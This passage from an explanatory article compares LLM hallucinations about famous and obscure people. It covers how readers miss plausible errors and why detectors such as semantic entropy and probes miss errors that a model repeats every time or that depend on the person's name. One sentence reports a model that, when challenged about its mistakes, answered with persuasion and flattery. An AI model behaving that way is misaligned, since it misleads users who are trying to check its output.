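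The checking method may make models look less precise on popular subjects than they are. The researchers compared each statement with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. For a sample of subjects, they collected 200 documents each and found that the first 20 contained only 41 percent of the information. People have probably written more about a popular subject outside those 20 documents, so a true but minor fact is more likely to go unconfirmed. That could explain part of GPT-5.4's lower precision on popular subjects, but not why DeepSeek V3.2 showed the reverse.

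The most recent figures concern guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55 percent. The company uses the term for how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions the model did not answer correctly

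The rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, so it knows unusually many facts and often guesses at the rest. Older rates are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones.

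The test covers a broad range of topics, and a single rate can't show whether a model guesses mostly about celebrities or mostly about obscure people. Suppose a model fails to answer 100 questions about people correctly, 40 about celebrities and 60 about obscure people, and it guesses on 59 of them. If it guesses equally often in both groups, about 24 of its errors are about celebrities and 35 about obscure people. If it usually declines when a name is unfamiliar, the same 59 errors might include 38 about celebrities and 21 about obscure people.

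## Do readers really miss errors that fit more often?

People who write about AI often treat it as obvious that plausible errors are the ones readers miss. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, for example, asserts that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch and that convincing false answers are the real trouble. If so, readers should miss a wrong birthplace for Obama more often than a made-up life of Brenda Johnston. Experiments give good evidence that people overlook errors close to the truth more often than outlandish ones. But an invented life is seldom outlandish, so this evidence only partly answers the question.

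### Subtle and sensational fabrications

Nahar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write "minor" and "major" hallucinations and tested them on 419 people in the United States in January 2024. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Each question had three possible answers, one true, one with subtle fabrications and one with large ones. Every participant saw answers to 18 questions, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A rating of 1 or 2 counted as recognising a fabrication.

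| | True answers | Subtle fabrications | Large fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Rated accurate (4 or 5) | 72.3% | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| Unsure (3) | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| Rated inaccurate (1 or 2) | 8.3% | 28.6% | 52.9% |

Participants accepted subtle fabrications almost twice as often as large ones. They could still distinguish subtle fabrications from true answers to some extent, since they rated the fabrications inaccurate more than three times as often as they did the true answers. Nahar and colleagues describe detection as near or below chance, because someone picking at random from the five ratings would choose 1 or 2, the ratings that counted as detection, 40 percent of the time. But "unsure" counted as a miss, so people could score below 40 percent and still be able to tell true answers from false ones.

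About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer warning that it might be inaccurate. The notice raised recognition of subtle fabrications from 25.3 to 31.8 percent and of large ones from 48.4 to 57.4 percent. It had almost no effect on how people rated true answers, so it didn't make them distrust everything. It also didn't make them less likely to "like" or share the fabrications. A warning is easy to add and does little harm, but people who saw it still failed to recognise more than two-thirds of the subtle fabrications.

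Afterwards, Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be hallucinations. The most common reason was that a claim could not be verified, which 70.6 percent selected, followed by logical errors (58 percent) and a lack of common sense (57.5 percent). If people do doubt claims they can't verify, this could protect them against invented biographies. A reader can look up most claims about Obama but may be unable to verify anything in a biography of Brenda Johnston. But people don't always know why they doubted something, and the experiment didn't test whether claims that were harder to verify got lower ratings.

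In a follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether web searches help readers notice errors. They analysed the ratings 560 people gave to answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only questions and answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves.

| Mean rating out of 5 | True answers | Subtle fabrications | Large fabrications |
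|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered belief in both kinds of fabrication, and who ran the search made no significant difference. Only people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. About 91 percent of the searches turned up a correct answer, yet the average rating for subtle fabrications stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale. Participants may not have read the results closely, or may not have noticed how they differed from the fabricated answer.

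People who enjoy analytical thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire, were better at doubting large fabrications but not subtle ones. They were nevertheless more confident in all their ratings.

### How closely these answers resemble errors about people

One of Nahar and colleagues' examples does concern a famous person, Napoleon. In the true answer, he is 5 feet 6.5 inches tall, slightly below average. In the subtle version, he is 5 feet 4 inches tall and people called him "Little Corporal" because he was so short. In the large version, he is 7 feet 2 inches tall. The subtle version fits the popular image of Napoleon and the large one contradicts it, so the example compares a fitting error with one that doesn't fit, like the claim that Italo Calvino was a football player, rather than with an invented life.

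Fit is also different from subtlety, meaning closeness to the truth. Chicago fits Obama as a birthplace even though it is thousands of miles from Honolulu, where he was born. A birthday that is wrong by one day is very close to the truth but fits no better than any other date.

People noticed large fabrications more often than subtle ones partly because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to make the large ones "substantial and noticeable". Some were sensational, such as the answer about neon green and a secret kept by the world's space agencies. Invented biographies are usually much more sober. A model gave the fictional Nicole Kevin Pratt a husband, three children and a job in brand management, none of which would strike a reader as odd. Readers would therefore probably recognize invented lives far less often than the 52.9 percent rate for large fabrications.

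### Overlooking a mistake about something you know

Psychologists have studied a closely related oversight, called the Moses illusion, for more than forty years. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review Erickson and Mattson's original 1981 experiments. Participants knew the relevant facts and knew that some questions might be flawed, but they answered the flawed questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3 percent of the time. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

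Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss errors because they don't know the facts as well as they think or because they don't try very hard. In one experiment, 200 people answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them flawed, and could always choose "This question can't be answered in this form". They then answered direct questions about the same facts, such as who took the animals on the Ark. They had fallen for 54 percent of the flawed questions, and for 52 percent when the researchers counted only facts that participants had demonstrably known.

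In another experiment, with 315 students, one group gained 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. These students fell for an average of 8.05 of the 20 flawed questions, compared with 9.58 in the group without payments. The payments reduced the illusion by only 16 percent, so lack of effort can't be the main cause.

A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember and look more closely only if the match is poor. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament men to whom God gave orders, so the match is good enough. Marsh and Yang (2017) point out that this habit makes sense because everyday speech is full of small errors. They add that people become less tolerant as errors become more blatant.

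Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested how much the closeness of the wrong word to the right one matters. They gave 200 people a set of 20 questions, half of them flawed. One group saw wrong words that were close to the right ones, such as Moses for Noah, and the other saw less close ones, such as Goliath. Several questions were about more recent famous people. One used the legend that Washington chopped down a tree as a boy, with Lincoln in his place for the first group and Nixon for the second.

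| Flawed questions that participants recognised | Close substitute | Less close substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Under time pressure, while memorising a pattern | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| With unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |

Compared with the fabrication experiments, this is better evidence that fit itself makes an error harder to notice. All the questions were equally serious in tone, and most participants probably knew the facts, since they answered the error-free versions correctly about 90 percent of the time. Yet they missed the close substitutes about 70 percent of the time, even with unlimited time to think.

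People did seem to sense that something was wrong. When they fell for a flawed question under time pressure, they were about 74 percent confident in their answer, compared with 89 percent when they answered a sound question correctly. A reader may therefore feel slightly less sure about Chicago without working out why.

In the Moses illusion, the mistake is in a part of the question that people don't need to think about, because they are asked only for the number of animals. But a person who asks a chatbot where Obama was born will look straight at the name of the city, which is where the model's error would be. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether each was true, people missed the error in only 26.5 percent of them. The higher figures are probably a better guide to what happens when someone reads a long biography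 for one fact and misses a mistake in another.

People can even miss an error because of a shared name alone. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question about the famous line that Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, although they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician, not the astronaut. Readers might also fail to notice when a chatbot confuses two people who share a name, even if the borrowed details don't fit the person at all.

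### Whether expertise protects

Experts should have an advantage, since they know more of the facts that an error could contradict. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, some with false assumptions. One question was in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were searching for gold. The students noticed more errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some even when the researchers bolded and underlined the errors, so skipping over the words can't fully explain why they missed them.

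Expertise also gave a limited advantage with text from a language model. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write false answers to health questions and mixed them with correct ones. They asked 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one to judge 50 answers each.

| Share of correct judgements | Medical experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Questions based on articles from a health website | 81% | 67% |
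| Consumers' questions about medicines | 73% | 58% |
| Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 59% | 51% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. About 74 percent of the answers in the full collection contained a hallucination, so if the sample had the same mix, someone who called every answer false would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The experts did better than that only on the questions from the health website. They also reported checking the answers in medical reference works, so their lead over laypeople doesn't come from knowledge alone.

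The library's questions averaged about 42 words, compared with 7 or 8 in the other two collections, and often described a person's own circumstances. The experts led by only eight percentage points on the library's questions, though that collection was also the smallest of the three.

People in both studies knew they were looking for errors. In ordinary work they may not be looking, and knowing that models hallucinate is not enough to catch the errors. According to Axios, a reporter who covered AI lost his job in 2026 for publishing quotations that a model had made up, and *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. An invented quotation can fit especially well because the speaker is real and might well have said something similar.

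*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people were better at catching flawed questions when flawed questions were more common. If the same is true of chatbot answers, readers will miss a larger share of errors as models become more accurate, because they will have less reason to stay alert. The total number of missed errors could still fall, since there would be fewer to catch.

### Relying on a convincing wrong answer

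The studies above asked people to judge answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, instead asked 308 people to answer eight difficult questions with help from a simulated chatbot called Theta. Each question, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, had two possible answers. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

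| Participants who gave the same answer as Theta | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people followed it more often when it was wrong. This was because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one people already found more plausible. The researchers warn against generalising from this result, and the agreement rates would be lower for easier questions. But it does show how readily people accept a false answer that matches their expectations, as a fitting error about a famous person does.

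An explanation made people more likely to follow Theta whether its answer was right or wrong. The effect was weaker when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People followed 69.7 percent of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three of the wrong explanations were inconsistent, so the size of the difference may depend on those questions.

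This result is as relevant to invented biographies as to errors that fit. An invented life is often coherent, so it contains few of the contradictions that made people doubt Theta. It also contains plenty of the kind of supporting detail that made people more willing to believe Theta.

Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Even readers who spot-check a mostly true text may miss its errors, since they will seldom pick a false sentence to check.

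Questioning the chatbot about a suspicious claim may not reveal whether it is true either. In a Harvard study reported by Axios, consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more its replies relied on persuasion, including flattery.

### Remembering that a plausible claim was false

If a reader does find out that Obama wasn't born in Chicago, the plausibility of the error may also affect whether the correction lasts.

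Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, studied this by showing 328 people little-known claims about countries. Some were plausible but false, such as the claim that Dubai has the most skyscrapers of any city. Others were implausible but true, such as the claim that you can marry a dead person in France. After each claim, participants saw the label "true", the label "false" or a question mark. They then solved arithmetic problems before taking a memory test.

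Someone who says a claim was false may remember the label or be guessing, so Ford and Nadarevic used a statistical model to separate the two. People remembered a label better when it was surprising, as "false" is for a plausible claim. But when they had forgotten the label, they were more likely to guess "true" for a plausible claim than for an implausible one. These tendencies work against each other. The overall effect of plausibility on correct answers appears to be small, since it wasn't statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, although they report replicating it.

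A correction of "Chicago" therefore has the advantage of surprising the reader. But once the reader forgets the correction, Chicago will seem as plausible as before. A reader who has never heard of Brenda Johnston has no reason to find "Portland" more plausible than any other American city.

An error can also affect people who never noticed it. Wertgen and Richter (2020) describe earlier experiments in which readers picked up false information from a text and used it in later knowledge tests, even though they knew in principle that it was false. Rapp, Hinze and Kohlhepp (2014) found that people made far fewer such mistakes later if they had been asked to correct the text while reading it. Correcting a text works only for readers who can supply the right fact, so it is better suited to errors about celebrities than to invented biographies.

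### Readers who know nothing about the person

Almost all of this psychology concerns people who could have caught an error because they knew the truth. With a stranger, they don't. The difference is easier to see if we split the chance that a reader becomes suspicious into parts:

chance of suspicion = kn + (1 − kn)g

Here k is the chance that the reader knows a fact that contradicts the claim, n is the chance of noticing the contradiction, and g is the chance of doubting the claim for some other reason, such as a general distrust of chatbots. The Moses experiments measure n and show that it is lower for errors that fit, but n has no effect if k is zero.

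The following values are invented, apart from n, which is roughly in line with the Moses experiments.

| Claim | k | n | g | Chance of suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Chicago | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 46% |
| A wrong date for a minor event in Obama's career | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | 0 | – | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same, if the reader doubts that a chatbot could know about her | 0 | – | 0.4 | 40% |

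On these numbers, the error that fits Obama well is nevertheless the easiest to catch. By contrast, a stranger who read ChatGPT's false story about the murder of Arve Hjalmar Holmen's sons would have known nothing to contradict the claim that he had gone to prison, though the seriousness of the accusation might have prompted a search. Holmen himself knew at once that the story was false because it was about him.

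However, the example of famous people's birthplaces may overstate how often readers catch errors. Readers tend to know the facts that books and news articles repeat, and models seldom get those facts wrong. The remaining errors in a celebrity's biography are therefore likely to be about details that most readers don't know either. For these details k is close to zero, so errors about famous people may in practice be about as hard to suspect as invented biographies of unknown ones, though this is an inference.

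The most important quantity is then g, which could go either way. A reader may trust a detail about Obama because the rest of his biography is familiar and correct, and distrust an article about Brenda Johnston because none of it is. The participants who cited unverifiable claims as a reason for doubt would presumably react this way. But on questions where few people knew the truth, they followed Theta's wrong answers more than three-quarters of the time, even when it gave no reasons.

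None of these experiments varied how famous the person was. To compare the two kinds of error directly, researchers could show readers short biographies of famous and unknown people. Each biography would have a true version, a version with one error that fits and a version with one error that doesn't. The unknown people would also have wholly invented biographies. Researchers would also need to find out what readers already knew, which is hard to do without affecting the result. Nahar and colleagues decided not to ask participants whether they knew the answers, because asking would have made them think harder about accuracy.

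## Do automatic detectors miss the errors that fit?

A reader who has never heard of Brenda Johnston has nothing to check a claim about her against. An automatic detector can instead examine the model's own signals, which requires no encyclopedia or web search.

In tests with short answers, automatic detectors catch generic guesses fairly well. They do much worse with wrong answers that depend on the person's name or that the model repeats every time. The evidence that detectors miss errors that fit the person is indirect, because nobody has sorted errors by how well they fit and then run detectors on them.

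### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If an answer has T tokens, its score is their geometric mean:

answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, their geometric mean. A low score suggests that the answer may be wrong. Taking the mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long.

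A detector called P(True) shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and measures the probability the model assigns to "true".

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to sort them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu" count as one. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

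semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

A fuller version weights each answer by its probability, but the two versions perform about equally well. The following answers are invented.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Obama born? (stable and right) | Honolulu 10 | 0 |
| Where was Obama born? (stable and wrong) | Chicago 10 | 0 |
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland 4, Columbus 3, Dallas 2, Boston 1 | 1.28 |

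The guesses about Johnston stand out, but the stable error about Obama gets the same score as the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they write that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Probes can also detect errors. A probe takes the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, such as the last token, and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. It needs many answers already marked right or wrong to learn from, and access to the network's internal values, which companies seldom give for their commercial models.

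Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and an AUROC below that means the detector tends to score right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

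Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a simple probe. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes a newer probe that measures how concentrated the network's attention is and needs only one answer. It reached about 0.84 on trivia questions. None of these figures shows which errors the detectors missed.

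### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers about parents, spouses and birth dates by whether they depended on the person's name. For each kind of error, they then trained probes on 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tested answer probability and, on a separate sample, agreement among five answers to the same question.

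| AUROC | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

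Answer probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, which makes sense if the model produces them in much the same way as it recalls facts. Agreement did a little better, so associated errors must vary slightly more than correct answers do.

Even a detector that scores 0.69 would be less useful in practice than the score suggests. At one cut-off, Cheang and colleagues flagged 60 percent of associated errors, but also 32 percent of correct answers. When the errors were unassociated, they flagged 87 percent of the errors and 7.5 percent of correct answers. Of every hundred answers LLaMA gave about the most popular people, about 52 were correct and 14 were associated errors. Leaving aside the unassociated errors, a detector with the rates for associated errors would flag about 8 of the 14 errors and 17 of the correct answers, so about two out of three warnings would be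 false alarms.

Some of the gap comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, so any detector that in effect measures dependence on the name was bound to do badly on these errors. But I don't think the result is only an artefact, because the probes could have picked up any other sign of falsehood in the network, and they picked up little.

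A single overall score can hide this weakness. For a detector that needs no training, such as answer probability, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = a × AUROC(associated) + (1 − a) × AUROC(unassociated)

where a is the associated share of all errors. That share was 16 percent for LLaMA, which gives a respectable 0.80. If associated errors made up 62 percent, the estimate for a model that has learned to decline many questions about unfamiliar people and is answering about the most popular ones, the overall score would drop to 0.63. This assumes that the two separate scores stay the same. The detector would look worse only because the model had stopped making the errors that are easy to detect.

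Training a model to refuse also works less well for associated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. The figure was only 33 percent when they trained and tested it on associated errors. Unassociated errors look alike inside the network, so the model can learn a general rule from examples, whereas each associated error reflects a different person and leaves little to generalise from.

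The version trained on unassociated errors refused the questions behind associated errors about as often as those it had originally answered correctly.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by stability instead. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, and inconsistent if the answers varied. The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

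| AUROC | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's score drops almost automatically on these errors, because the researchers selected them for consistency across answers, which the method counts as evidence of correctness. The score can even fall below 0.5, since correct answers sometimes vary a little and are then rated more likely to be wrong than an error that never varies. The lower scores for P(True) and the probe are more informative, because neither was used to sort the errors.

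Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

A model's answer can be wrong even when the model gives it every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some question sets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated every time were incorrect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. That rate won't carry over, because those questions are much harder than most questions about a celebrity's life and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

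Part of this stability may come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 trivia questions. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or more, while the chat versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. When sampled again, the chat models repeated 68.4 percent of these near-certain errors. Simple remedies, such as telling the model to be careful or to correct itself, removed at most about 8 percent of near-certain errors while preserving at least 97 percent of the correct answers.

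Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for chat models. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, since they also tested chat models. One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues calculated the AUROC only for the near-certain errors, the ones they sampled again.

Reasoning before answering may also make models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. But the models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the share of problems they got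 wrong more than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7. Althoubi tested only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so we don't know whether the same happens with facts about people, where reasoning helps models recall much of what they have stored.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it is able to give the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that models made despite having shown that they could answer correctly. Between 9 and 43 percent of these were high-certainty errors. A probe trained specifically on the high-certainty errors did only 1 to 5 percent better than general methods.

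Self-consistent errors, associated errors and errors that fit have different definitions, and nobody has established how much they overlap. The results on agreement suggest that an associated error can vary from one attempt to the next. A self-consistent error can also have little to do with the subject. Lee and colleagues report that LLaMA 2 answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten when asked which tennis world number one is the child of Melanie Molitor. Molitor's daughter is Martina Hingis. Disturbing the names in the question hardly changed the model's predictions, so the answer apparently depended more on tennis in general than on Molitor.

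The categories also differ in how their frequency varies with fame. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues found were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, not for the most famous ones. Associated errors, by contrast, are rare for obscure people.

### Detecting errors in whole biographies

Repeated sampling is harder to use on a biography, because one version may describe the person's family while another describes their work. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They treated the claim as suspect if the answers varied a lot. This worked better overall than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. All 21 people had a Wikipedia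 article but no extensive biographies online, so the test provides little evidence about errors in celebrities' biographies.

Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish false details from invented lives. They call a text aligned if the model has enough knowledge and the text agrees with it, misaligned if the model has the knowledge but the text contradicts it, and fabricated if the model lacks the knowledge. Their method, SHINE, has two steps:

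1. It adds random noise to the model's representation of the names and other key terms in the request. If the model's predictions for the biography hardly change, SHINE labels the text fabricated.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the noise makes the words of the biography more or less likely. If they become less likely, they probably came from what the model knows about the person, and SHINE labels the text aligned. If some become clearly more likely, it labels the text misaligned. In unclear cases, it samples more answers and looks for contradictions.

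| Biographies that SHINE labelled correctly | Aligned | Misaligned | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| LLaMA 3 | 84% | 76% | 98% |
| Mistral | 89% | 88% | 95% |

These results don't show that SHINE can catch errors that fit, because the misaligned biographies did not contain natural mistakes. The researchers had a language model change half of the facts to contradict Wikipedia. One biography made the actress Anna May Wong one of the first Martian film stars, and another made the director Ram Gopal Varma an alien from the planet Zorgon. The Chicago error is very different because it depends on Obama's name. Noise in the name should make the error less likely, and SHINE would then count it as a sign that the text is aligned. This is a prediction based on how the method works, and Lee and colleagues didn't test such a case.

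The fabricated biographies are closer to real ones. Lee and colleagues took names the model knew little about, gave each person a random wrong occupation, and asked for a biography. Some standard detectors did very badly on these texts. Answer probability flagged 0 to 6 percent of them, depending on the model, but at least 70 percent of the misaligned ones. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated samples, flagged 16 to 63 percent of the fabricated biographies. Semantic entropy flagged 88 to 98 percent.

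A detector that would catch a single invented answer can miss an invented biography. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, answer probability was good at identifying one-line guesses about unfamiliar people. A claim that someone is a Martian film star would be improbable in any biography, but a full invented biography contains many conventional sentences, each likely after the ones before it, which may be why its average probability looks normal.

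Detectors also seem to have trouble with invented publications. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that an entropy signal pointed the wrong way on questions about citations, and concluded that somebody has to look the citations up. Such a signal might therefore give no useful warning when a model attributes the wrong paper to Andrej Karpathy.

### Asking a second model

If one model keeps repeating an error, another may not share it. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of them.

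They used this to build a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe examines the second model's internal state. The final score combines both probes:

error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The researchers chose the value of λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on separate data. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With the largest Qwen model as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's internal state added nothing. Perhaps the large models helped mainly because they knew more of the answers.

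*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) also found, in a test on images, that a different model caught more of GPT-6.1's errors than a second call to GPT-6.1 did (14 of 23, compared with 4).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

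The 60 percent and the 9.6 percent measure different things:

chance that the second model repeats the error = chance that it is also wrong × chance that it gives the same wrong answer if it is

Kim and colleagues measured only the last factor. If the second model is also wrong on a quarter of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, it repeats 15 percent of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues' figure is even lower because they counted only errors that the second model repeated consistently, and because open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones.

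Using more models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and that answer was marked wrong. Two of the six answers were right but in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models had all gone wrong for the same reason, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the error.

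Different models can invent the same thing even when they have no list of options to choose from. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined made-up names in computer code and found that 55 percent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other inventions. The researchers suggest that gaps in the training text confuse different models about modules in similar ways.

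Errors about people might divide in a similar way. Different models learn from much of the same web text, where Obama and Chicago often appear together, so a second model could easily make the same mistake. Two models that invent a life for Brenda Johnston are less likely to invent the same one, just as three chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. If so, a second model would help least with the errors that the first model's own signals already miss. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found counts against this idea, but they didn't test biographical facts or separate errors by how strongly each error depended on the subject.

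## Does checking against sources catch both kinds?

Looking claims up is the obvious way to catch errors that neither a model's own signals nor a second model reveals. It works well for many errors about famous people. For an invented biography, a search often finds nothing, and whether the checker catches the invention depends on how it treats an empty result.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checkers as usually having one component that retrieves evidence for a claim and another that classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient to judge it. A biography contains many claims, so a checker must first split the text into claims and, if time is short, choose which to check. Human fact-checkers follow much the same steps.

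### Splitting the text and choosing claims

Splitting a biography into atomic facts isolates a wrong birthplace in an otherwise correct sentence. But sometimes the error is in the link between two correct facts. For example, Claude wrongly credited a real deep learning paper to Andrej Karpathy, who does work in that field. A checker that verifies only his field and the paper's existence will miss the false claim that he wrote it.

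Splitting an unknown person's biography into separate claims risks obscuring who each claim is about. "She trained as a nurse" is true of millions of women. Even if the checker adds the name and searches for a nurse called Brenda Johnston, it may well find a page about a different Brenda Johnston and use it to confirm the claim.

Checking everything is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check a single biography, and most readers will look up only a few claims. If a share p of the claims is true and a reader checks k of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one error is

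1 − pᵏ

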